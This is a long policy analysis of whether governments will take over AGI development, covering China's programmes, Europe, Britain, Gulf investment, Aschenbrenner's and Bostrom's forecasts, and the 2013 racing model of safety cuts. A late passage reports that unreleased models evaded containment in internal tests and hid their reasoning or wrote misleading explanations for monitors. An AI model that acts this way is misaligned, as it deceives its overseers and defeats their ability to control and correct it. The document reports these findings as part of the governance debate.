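It is fairly well established that Chinese officials want AGI and that public money pays for research on it. Claims that China has a national AGI project often rest on evidence like this, but nobody has published good evidence of a central programme to build AGI.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) makes the fullest case that the Chinese government is pursuing AGI. It notes that the 2017 plan already listed "general artificial intelligence" models and theory as a research topic, and that in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to win the advantage in AI. But it quotes no speech in which Xi mentions AGI, and acknowledges that his 2018 speech on AI did not use the term. The Chinese phrase for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose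 AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. When the industry ministry called for "general large models" in manufacturing in June 2025, the article treated this as AGI entering national industrial strategy, but the ministry may only have wanted better software in factories.

Public spending on AGI research is easier to confirm. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which aims to build agents with the core mental abilities of a human. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Other places offered prizes and subsidies, and a competition in Anhui province drew more than 300 teams.

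CSET argues that China has not played down its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI and funds several routes to it at once. These include computing modelled on the brain and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely route. By funding many approaches, China avoids the mistake that critics found in Japan's Fifth Generation project. But it spreads its money over many institutes, provinces and methods, whereas the Manhattan Project had one general in charge of both of the bomb fuels it pursued.

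Even the Jamestown article predicts that companies will do the decisive work. In its account, the state builds computing centres, pays for research, runs competitions and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into systems at scale. One of its notes quotes an official text that calls for an innovation system "led by enterprises". Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers were not aiming at AGI, though he acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about it. He and the article disagree about what officials hope for, but both describe companies building the models.

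A secret programme is harder to rule out. The lithography project shows that Beijing can hide a large effort for years, but that people inside will eventually talk to reporters. An AGI project would be harder to hide from the industry, because it would need many chips and some of the best researchers. Most of those researchers work at technology giants or private start-ups, which are short of chips and would notice losing either. A military laboratory could easily be doing modest work in secret, but a secret project ahead of DeepSeek and Moonshot is unlikely.

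Some American claims that China has a state AGI project would be very hard to disprove. The commission that asked Congress for an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024 said that China was pursuing "state-led and seemingly private efforts", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Anyone who assumes that private firms are fronts for the state will count every success by DeepSeek as evidence of a state project. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* similarly treats DeepSeek's emergence as confirmation of a race between the United States and China, on the grounds that both DeepSeek and the Chinese government aim to build AGI. A company and its government can share a goal without running a joint project, as OpenAI and the White House sometimes do.

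Beijing may be growing more worried about very advanced AI. In November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan calling this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not propose slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Two months before it appeared, CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

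### How far behind the Chinese models are

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or learned weights, in July 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, one of its fellows, calling K3 probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Estimates of its distance from the American models vary with what people measure:

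- Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap in performance between Chinese and American models at 6% in June, the smallest on record and down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
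- In a joint American and British government test of hacking ability, K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the best American models, as Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported.
- In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap could grow to nine months. He cited export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

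The hacking result matters most for the balance of power, because governments care more about cyberattacks than about general test scores. It also suggests that the gap in a particular skill can be large even when the average gap is small. These comparisons cover only companies' models, however, so they would not include a stronger government model if Beijing had one.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, complicates the comparison with the United States. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all described large efforts to copy their models' abilities through networks of disguised accounts, and Anthropic blamed DeepSeek among others. Chan thinks distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress, since Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations. But a company that can learn from a rival's product needs less money from the state, so the open sale of American models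 may have helped keep Chinese AI private.

### The race that writers expected

De Garis expected defence ministries to drive a race between the United States and China. The two countries do compete over AI, but most of the daily competition is between companies, much of it within the same country. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argued that American firms were racing towards AGI and that China was not. The argument fits the Chinese government better than Chinese companies, since DeepSeek and Alibaba had both named AGI as a goal. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, makes a similar contrast, describing Chinese officials as preoccupied with state control and with getting AI used at every level of the economy.

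Each government has instead tried to control what the companies need. Washington restricts the chips that Chinese firms can buy, while Beijing restricts where researchers can go and who can buy the firms, and is trying to develop replacements for the chips. In Shulman and Armstrong's model, each competitor decides how much safety to give up for speed, and in 2026 companies make most of those decisions. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that commercial rivalry already leads developers to cut corners.

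Proposals for restraint have changed to include companies as well as states. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that ordinary arms control suits AI badly, because civilian and military systems are often identical and inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on ways to tell military systems apart, such as watermarks or distinct hardware. Gubrud in 1997 and McGinnis in 2010 had discussed agreements between states. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, though China's short record of the meeting gave little more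 detail.

### Europe, Britain and the Gulf

The European Union has come closest to proposing a shared public laboratory. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "AI gigafactories". She compared the plan to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments pay for together. Each site would have about 100,000 advanced chips, roughly four times as many as JUPITER, Europe's strongest public supercomputer. That is half as many as xAI's Colossus had in early 2025. The fund is about a sixth of what Meta expects to spend in 2026.

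Unlike CERN, the gigafactories depend on private investment. Under rules that EU governments approved in January 2026, the EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computers, the host countries at least match that, and private investors pay most of the rest. Companies would then use the sites to train their own models, whereas a CERN for AI would employ the researchers and own the results. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed one in January 2025 and put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. That would buy about one leading AI supercomputer a year at mid-2026 prices, with little left for salaries. No government has agreed to fund the proposal.

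Europe's public models are small. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, companies and computing centres, has €37.4 million to build open models for European languages, about what Japan's Fifth Generation project spent in an average year. Switzerland, which is outside the EU, got further. In September 2025 two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which they had trained on a public machine. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's, and performed about as well as open models that companies had released a year earlier. Apertus shows that public institutions can still train a competent general model, but not one that rivals the leading models. Europe's strongest developer, Mistral, is a private French company.

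Britain has not tried to build a leading model. Its Sovereign AI Unit, announced in 2025 with up to £500 million, invests in British companies and provides them with computing power. That sum is about 1% of the £45 billion a year that Hogarth asked readers to imagine in 2018. The government's main AI research computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 chips. Google DeepMind, which is still based in London, has access to far more chips, but Britain owns no part of the company.

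The United Arab Emirates did try to build models itself. In September 2023 a research institute owned by the Abu Dhabi government released Falcon 180B, which it had trained on as many as 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. The model briefly led a public ranking of open models. No government laboratory has had a better result, but Falcon led only among models that anyone could download, and the institute has not come near the frontier since.

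Gulf states have since put much more effort into buying shares in American AI developers. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX, set up in 2024, has bought stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. In February 2026 MGX was one of the main investors in Anthropic's $30 billion fundraising, which was co-led by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the investment firm Coatue. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, put $3 billion into xAI the same month. Foreign governments therefore own parts of the leading American developers, while the US government, as far as is publicly known, does not. These minority stakes give them little control, and the Gulf states still need Washington's permission to buy advanced American chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each.

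| State | Main public programme | Strongest domestic model | Distance from the frontier in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Venture fund of $138 billion over about twenty years; secret chip-machine project | Kimi K3, from the private company Moonshot | About four to nine months |
| European Union | €20 billion for gigafactories | Mistral's models, from a private company | Behind the best Chinese models |
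| Britain | Up to £500 million for sovereign AI | None from the state; Google DeepMind is American-owned | No public model to compare |
| United Arab Emirates | State-owned shares in American developers | Falcon, from a state institute | Far behind |

### The closest match to the early forecasts

None of these countries has the kind of national institution de Garis described, one that builds the strongest machines. BIGAI has the closest formal purpose, since a government set it up to pursue general intelligence, but private Chinese firms make the leading models. The Shenzhen laboratory has the secrecy, urgency and state command of the bomb project, but it builds equipment rather than AI models.

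China comes closest to the state-takeover forecast, because it already has many of the powers a takeover would require. It has seats on some company boards and shares in some developers, it can keep researchers in the country, and it has shown that it will cancel a deal it dislikes. If Chinese leaders became convinced that superintelligence was near, they would face fewer legal obstacles to a takeover than an American president would. Tomasik's looser prediction, that governments would at least partner closely with the leading company, fits China better than the United States. But Beijing has had these powers throughout and has not used them to move model development into the state, apparently because it gets most of what it wants from companies it can already direct.

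Private companies therefore lead outside the United States too, so American distrust of government cannot fully explain their lead. However, China is not a fully independent case. Most of the Chinese firms started after ChatGPT's release, so they already knew what to build. American laboratories had also published many of the methods, and Chinese firms could copy their products. If China had developed this technology first, without that example, its government might have had to pay for much more of the work.

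## Whether governments will still take over

No government had taken over a leading AI company by December 2026. People who still expect a takeover say that governments usually move late and that nothing has yet frightened officials badly enough. On this view, the early forecasters were wrong about who would build AGI but right about who would end up in charge of it. Without a deadline, this prediction can't be proven wrong. The best-known recent defender of this view was more careful and gave dates.

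### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had recently fired, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *The Project* he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought it insane to suppose that the government would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence. He presented this mainly as a prediction rather than a recommendation, though he also thought a government project was the only sane option.

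He expected that by 2025 or 2026 AI would bring the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. A year or two later, AI agents would begin to automate software engineering and other office jobs. Leading scientists, executives and officials would gradually come to agree that AGI was close. Along the way he expected the first terrifying demonstrations, such as an AI that helps a novice make a biological weapon or breaks into critical systems by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories might cause another scare. Officials would then see AI as a decisive military technology and ask whether they needed a new Manhattan Project.

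Aschenbrenner did not think a government project had to mean nationalisation. He imagined a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the laboratories, which would "voluntarily" agree to merge. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He pointed out that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his version would give companies an unusually large role for a weapon of that importance.

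He expected the government to act late and clumsily, as it had before. Einstein's letter of 1939 led to a committee that gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, and the full bomb programme did not start until the end of 1941. His other precedent was Covid. In early March 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending of more than 10% of GDP.

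The Covid example is good evidence that the US government can spend enormous sums at short notice, but weaker evidence that it takes over the work. Most of that money went to households and businesses, and drug companies made the vaccines, which the government bought.

| What Aschenbrenner expected | His date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings big technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025 or 2026 | Close: Anthropic and OpenAI alone were selling at a rate of about $95 billion a year in their latest reported quarters |
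| AI beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | Yes, at least in mathematics |
| Frightening demonstrations | Before officials become alarmed | Several, mostly in hacking |
| Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026 or 2027 | A commission asked for one in 2024; the White House chose a voluntary accord |
| The laboratories merge and the core team moves to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | No sign of it |

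AI has kept roughly to Aschenbrenner's timetable. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. This progress makes his forecast of a government project easier to test. If AI had stalled, he could have said that the government had no reason to act yet. Now, the absence of a project by the end of 2028 would count heavily against him.

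### The commission's Manhattan Project

In the first recommendation of its November 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, urged Congress to set up and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Under the plan, the executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI supplies its highest purchasing priority.

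The commission used the bomb project's name for a quite different plan, in which the companies would have kept their laboratories and shareholders and the government would have been a very large customer. Congress did not act on the plan, and during the next two years the companies found the money elsewhere.

For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how a government-backed project could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces veterans, laboratory staff and constitutional lawyers. They declined to choose between nationalisation, contracts and looser incentives, and focused on problems that any version would have to solve. But during a laboratory tour for an earlier report, one researcher had taken Jeremie Harris aside and asked the brothers to recommend nationalising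 frontier research.

In the sequence Bostrom described in 2014, intelligence agencies watch the leading projects before anyone seizes them. But American agencies cannot lawfully spy on American companies, whereas Chinese agencies can and do. In April 2025, Harris and Harris concluded that Beijing might at any given time know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington did. Washington has since learned more through voluntary testing, but only what the companies choose to show.

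### Electricity or the bomb

By Aschenbrenner's premises, electricity should also have led to a national project. It was very powerful, it spread quickly, and modern armies depend on it because their tanks and missiles are made in factories that run on it. Yet private inventors and companies did most of the early work, and the American armed forces buy power as they buy steel and computers.

Governments could leave these technologies open because they only needed to guard the last few steps. Anyone may learn how to generate electricity, but building a stealth bomber also takes the blueprints and engineers who understand them. Nuclear weapons are unusual in how much of the supply chain the state controls. If AI is an ingredient in many products, a government can buy it on the open market and keep its own plans and data secret. The Pentagon does roughly this when it runs commercial models on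 its classified networks.

The comparison depends on how much work lies between a trained model and a military result. In 2024 there was a lot, since models needed extra software and careful instructions to finish a long task, and were much more useful with a customer's private information. By 2026 agents could do long jobs largely by themselves. In hacking, very little work remained, because a model that can find a flaw in software can often exploit it too.

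Stolen model weights are also quicker to exploit than stolen plans for a power station, which the thief must still build, because anyone with enough chips can run the model immediately. A government that thought a particular model decisive would therefore have good reason to put it, and the people who know how to make the next one, under tight security. AI also resembles the bomb in that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of scarce chips, which a state can count and control much as it does uranium.

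Electricity did not always stay private either. France nationalised most of its industry in 1946 and Britain followed in 1948, mainly for economic and political reasons. The US government took over the telephone and telegraph companies in the summer of 1918, during the First World War, and gave them back a year later. So governments have taken over essential technologies fairly often, but usually after companies had developed them, and in America's case only temporarily.

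### A race that defeats itself

Other critics think a national project would be a mistake even if Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), using two assumptions from supporters of a race. These are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states behave rationally and understand this.

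A rival that believed both would have strong reason to sabotage the American project, or to start a war, before the project finished. Racing would also leave the Americans less time to make sure that people could control the system. If they won anyway, a handful of officials would hold overwhelming power, which would endanger the democracy the project was meant to defend. Katzke and Futerman concluded that both countries would prefer to hold back if each could trust the other to do so, a more hopeful picture than James Miller's prisoner's dilemma.

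Harris and Harris offer some evidence for this, though they want America to prepare for a project. One special forces operator told them that an attack costing about $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data centre worth $2 billion, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. They also advise that any American project try from the start to disrupt similar projects abroad, and Washington can hardly expect Beijing to leave an American project alone if it would sabotage a Chinese one.

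These arguments are reasons not to race, but they lower the odds of a national project only if officials find them convincing, and governments have knowingly started dangerous races before. Aschenbrenner would also answer that there is already a race between companies whose secrets China can steal, and that only a government project can get a lead big enough to slow down safely.

### Bostrom's proposal of 2025

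Bostrom's 2014 prediction did much to spread the idea that governments would nationalise AGI development. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), however, he proposed that ordinary companies develop AGI, with shareholders all over the world and under rules that governments set. He thought the world of June 2025 was already fairly close to this and that people should resist plans, such as nationalisation, that would move it further away.

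In Bostrom's fullest example, a single American company lists its shares on the stock market. Each share carries one, ten or a thousand votes, and founders might receive those with the most votes. Foreign governments and their citizens, including rivals of the United States, may buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government can still forbid a dangerous product, halt the development of more advanced models or insist on vetting staff. But it promises not to confiscate the company, and he describes ways to make that promise believable. The company could put data centres and copies of its models abroad, and presidents could sign treaties protecting investors. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys, so that American data centres would stop working unless enough of those governments kept approving.

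One of his reasons is fairness. A project owned by the United States would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compared the two arrangements using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a US project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. The difference is modest and, as he accepts, poor countries would have very little say under either plan. His practical reasons are better. Companies already exist, investors already fund them, and courts have long experience of protecting shareholders. A government agency for AGI would have to start from nothing while the technology advanced very quickly. He also fears that a secret state project would concentrate too much power.

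Bostrom's proposal does not retract his forecast, because he can think nationalisation likely and still think it a bad idea. He warns that AGI companies may be more exposed to seizure than defence contractors, which protect themselves by lobbying and by spreading factories across important political districts. An AGI company might earn huge profits while employing few people and being blamed for mass unemployment, which would make it a tempting target. In 2014 he had given national security as the motive for seizure, and by 2025 he had added envy and anger.

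The weak point of his plan is the government's promise. A government that believed AGI would decide the balance of power would have the strongest reason to break its word just when investors most needed it to keep it, and it would probably never let foreign governments hold switches for American data centres. His safeguards should work much better against politicians who want the money than against generals who want the technology. The ownership half of his plan has gone ahead without the safeguards. Anthropic has listed its shares in New York, and Gulf state funds own parts of several American developers.

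### The politics of ownership in 2026

Some politicians began to seek a public share in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 that the public own half of the large ones. Officials in the Trump administration held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the government acquiring shares or a portion of the profits. In July, Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, described Trump's plan to meet the heads of AI companies about a stake that would create "almost a partnership with the American public". OpenAI was reportedly discussing a 5% stake, which would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking by September. That is about eight times what the government paid for its share of Intel. No purchase had become public by December.

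Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, attacks all of these ideas in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and share purchases or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation. He objects to both because nobody knows beforehand what will work. Competition lets many firms try different things, he argues, but once the state owns part of the industry, officials have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support. He would use general regulation to deal with the dangers and broad taxes to raise money.

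Thierer's objection applies better to a stake that gives the government power over decisions, such as the golden share in US Steel, than to a passive 5% stake. But even a passive stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial reason to treat OpenAI's competitors badly, and the government buys from those competitors, licenses their chips and investigates them.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman went much further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026), which described AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He cited a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman read these thresholds as permission to do anything less. That is harsh, since a threshold for using an emergency power does not by itself excuse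 smaller harms. He passed over a more striking point for the takeover forecast, that a leading developer was asking Congress to let officials stop some releases.

Many readers thought his column proposed bailing out the companies. His reply on 2 November, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), said that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. This would conflict with the law, because the Act no longer covers seizing property and the owners would be entitled to compensation. But a bailout could also lead to a takeover, even without alarm about superintelligence. If investors lost patience with a laboratory that was losing billions, the government might acquire it by rescuing it, as it acquired most of the insurer AIG in 2008.

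Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Rogelberg, 2025). In June 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked him why the government should not take over Anthropic. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*, he answered that governments had built or helped to build almost every major technology before AI, and that he would not have chosen to leave this one to private firms. He opposed a complete takeover because the thought of either companies or the government having the technology alone frightened him.

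Amodei returned to the subject in September in a *Sunday Morning* interview, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said "We need to slow down" and called the pace of development a warning sign. *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) described him as favouring joint governance over control by the government alone. Amodei did not say how companies and officials would share decisions. He has pointed to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can replace most of the board and so remove him, but voters do not choose the trustees. His unease is better evidence of how little resistance Washington might meet than of what it will do, since at least one person running a leading project now says that the state should have a large part in the decisions.

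### Whether it would take a shock

Aschenbrenner and most others who expect a takeover think something frightening has to happen first. Several frightening incidents have already happened. Mills reported that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The government responded to these incidents, and to Anthropic's Mythos, mainly with voluntary measures.

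The government's harshest response was an export ban. According to TweakTown's account of the June interview, the government barred Anthropic from exporting its Mythos-class models after Amazon, an Anthropic investor, called the White House about vulnerabilities. The ban went further than the licensing rule Trump withdrew in 2025, and Anthropic had no right to refuse it. But Anthropic kept its models, its staff and control of its next training run.

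Deaths caused by AI might prompt a government to take over its development. Private contractors screened passengers at American airports before 11 September 2001, and within ten weeks of the attacks Congress had made the job federal. The comparison is imperfect because a government can train airport screeners in weeks, but not AI researchers.

An attack that killed many people or shut down essential services, and that investigators traced to a particular AI model, would do much to settle whether governments will take over. These are the conditions that are supposed to bring a takeover, so if Congress responded with compulsory licences and left the laboratories to their owners, the forecast would look wrong rather than late. If Washington instead took control after nothing more than classified briefings, that would show that officials can act on a forecast, which they declined to do in 2016.

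A shock could also come too late for a takeover to be useful. By the time one model frightens the government, rivals may be close to matching it, and anyone can download the best Chinese open-weight models, so seizing one American laboratory would achieve little. If open models took several years to match a dangerous ability after a leading company first demonstrated it, a government would have time to take over and benefit from doing so. In 2026 open models were somewhere between four and nine months behind in general ability, though the gap looked wider in hacking.

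### Whether the state could run it

Aschenbrenner wrote that he was "not confident" a government project would be competent, and called this perhaps the most important open question. He still favored one because he thought the alternatives were worse. He argued that a start-up cannot keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and that its chief executive should not have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

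Security is the best argument for a government takeover, but a takeover would not fix most of the weaknesses Harris and Harris found. A Taiwanese firm makes about 70% of the small controller chips that monitor servers. These chips keep working even when the server is off, so they are an attractive target for anyone who wants to spy on a data centre or disable it. Chinese factories make important parts of the power equipment. Moving this production to America or its allies would take years, and a federal agency would have to buy from the same suppliers in the meantime. A former Israeli intelligence officer told the brothers that achieving the protection they thought necessary would be "really hard". State ownership would not guarantee security either, since Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project.

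Staffing a government project would also be difficult. Harris and Harris say that a large share of the researchers at American laboratories are Chinese nationals, whom they regard as vulnerable to pressure from Beijing. A project that required ordinary security clearances would lose many of them, and they would take their knowledge with them. Los Alamos could recruit European refugees because most of them were enemies of Nazi Germany, the government it was racing.

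The Genesis Mission offers a small test of Thierer and Aschenbrenner's disagreement about the government's competence. If the Department of Energy's laboratories trained a general model as good as the companies' best of a year earlier, the state would have shown that it can do the basic work, at least with companies' help. Failure after several well-funded years would be strong evidence for Thierer. To test security, the government could hire a team with the skills of a foreign intelligence service to attack one of its own AI sites and one of a company's, then compare the results. Officials would have reason to keep the results secret, so the public might see only a sudden change in how eager they were to move the work to government sites.

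### Whether partial control would be enough

This dispute is partly about words. Aschenbrenner would count a set of defence contracts as a government project. Bostrom would call nearly the same arrangement an alternative to nationalisation, while Thierer uses "nationalisation" even for a minority shareholding. Aschenbrenner and Bostrom both describe private companies working under close government supervision, and they disagree mainly about whether the work should move to secure sites and whether foreigners should be able to invest.

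A government has control if it can order a developer to train a model, withhold it or hand it over, no matter who owns the company. Hegseth could let Anthropic keep its model in early 2026 because other companies were selling him similar ones.

That may change. Mills reported in November 2026, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than any on sale. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. In internal tests, researchers had found the models hard or impossible to contain, and some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Some favoured selling products that draw on the strongest models without giving customers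 the models themselves.

The idea was still under debate, and neither company had announced such a policy. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". But the practice had already begun on a small scale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic disclosed a model that it did not plan to release, though its staff used it heavily for coding and other work. The company described it as one of many exploratory versions and a noticeable improvement, though a smaller one than Mythos had been.

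If the best models stay inside the companies, the arrangement that has satisfied Washington so far begins to fail. The comparison with electricity assumes that anyone, including the army, can buy the product. Trump's order of June 2026 lets officials examine a model before its public release, so a company that never releases a model may never have to decide whether to show it to them. The Accord covers models in training, but through the companies' own controls and auditors. A few executives would then have sole use of the country's most capable AI, which Aschenbrenner thought no government would tolerate.

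Officials might be content with a private arrangement that gives only the intelligence agencies access to a company's internal models. That would be partial control, and outsiders might not hear of it for years. A public test would come if a company refused to give the Pentagon its strongest model when no rival had an equal. If the government accepted the refusal, or bargained over price and conditions as it does with Lockheed Martin, partial control would be enough for it even when the stakes were high. If it instead issued an order under the Defense Production Act and put cleared officials inside the laboratory to see that staff obeyed, Tomasik and Bostrom would have been right to expect a government takeover, but too early.

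## Which early strategic analyses depended on who builds AGI

Even if governments eventually take over, companies are making most of the decisions for now. Some of the best-known strategic writing on AGI did not account for this. Writers analyzed how competitors would treat safety, how to find hidden projects, how to limit projects by treaty and what a winner might do. Some of their conclusions hold whoever builds AGI, but others fail if the builder is a company.

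| Analysis | What it assumed about the builder | How it fares when companies build |
|---|---|---|
| Race between teams (2013) | Only that it wants to win | Stands, but needs a regulator added |
| Monitoring AI research (2014) | It needs little more than a computer | Wrong about training large models, largely right about new ideas |
| Arms control on the nuclear model | States own what they agree to limit | Needs amending, because states must bind companies by law |
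| Decisive strategic advantage (2014) | The leading project is free to use its lead | Needs amending, because a government can intervene while the lead is small |
| International collaboration (2014) | States have projects to merge | Mostly falls |
| Openness (2017) | Companies do much of the research | Stands |

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first AI in which skipping safety precautions makes a team faster but a disaster more likely. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

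A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected score of 0.5. But if one cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time, and its expected score rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety until they reach a level of 0.5.

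At that point neither team gains by changing its safety level alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. A team that cut its safety to 0.4 would expect 0.595 × 0.4, or 0.238, and one that raised it to 0.6 would expect 0.405 × 0.6, or 0.243, compared with 0.25 for staying put. The race now ends in disaster half the time, and each team expects half of what it would if both had been careful.

The same balance gives the general formula. With *n* teams, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. The cut also adds risk in the one race in *n* that the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss from this added risk when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, teams choose total safety. With µ and *e* still at 1, the risk of disaster is two-thirds with three teams and 80% with five.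 With two teams, halving the enmity removes the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing the teams' capabilities increases the risk of disaster. In the two-team example, the risk rises from one half to two thirds, whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams' capabilities. For example, if both are known and the leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.5, the leader can set its safety at 0.3. The follower could then draw level only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader's safety can therefore be as high as its lead but no higher, and the average lead between two such teams is only a third.

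More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, in which case extra teams can make the race slightly safer. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ (the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting) at 4, the formula gives a 4.7% risk for two teams and 4.0% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five.

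The mathematics of the race model does not require teams to be states. The paper's remedies range from trust between nations to mergers between groups, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with firms in place of teams. The lead taken by companies therefore undermines the race model less than it undermines forecasts that governments would build AGI.

Companies may differ from states in their enmity. When teams don't know one another's capabilities, the risk depends on the enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50% risk as two national projects with an enmity of 1. Nationalisation would reduce the number of competitors and probably make them more hostile, so it might not make the race safer. Company founders can be hostile too. Musk helped start OpenAI partly because he feared what Hassabis would do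 with AGI.

A bigger difference is that one government can give orders to several companies, and the 2013 model includes no such authority. If a law made both teams in the example choose total safety, each team's expected score would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, so both should want the law. A promise without penalties, like the White House Accord, would not last in the model, because a team whose rival kept the promise could raise its expected score to about 0.54 by cutting its safety to 0.82.

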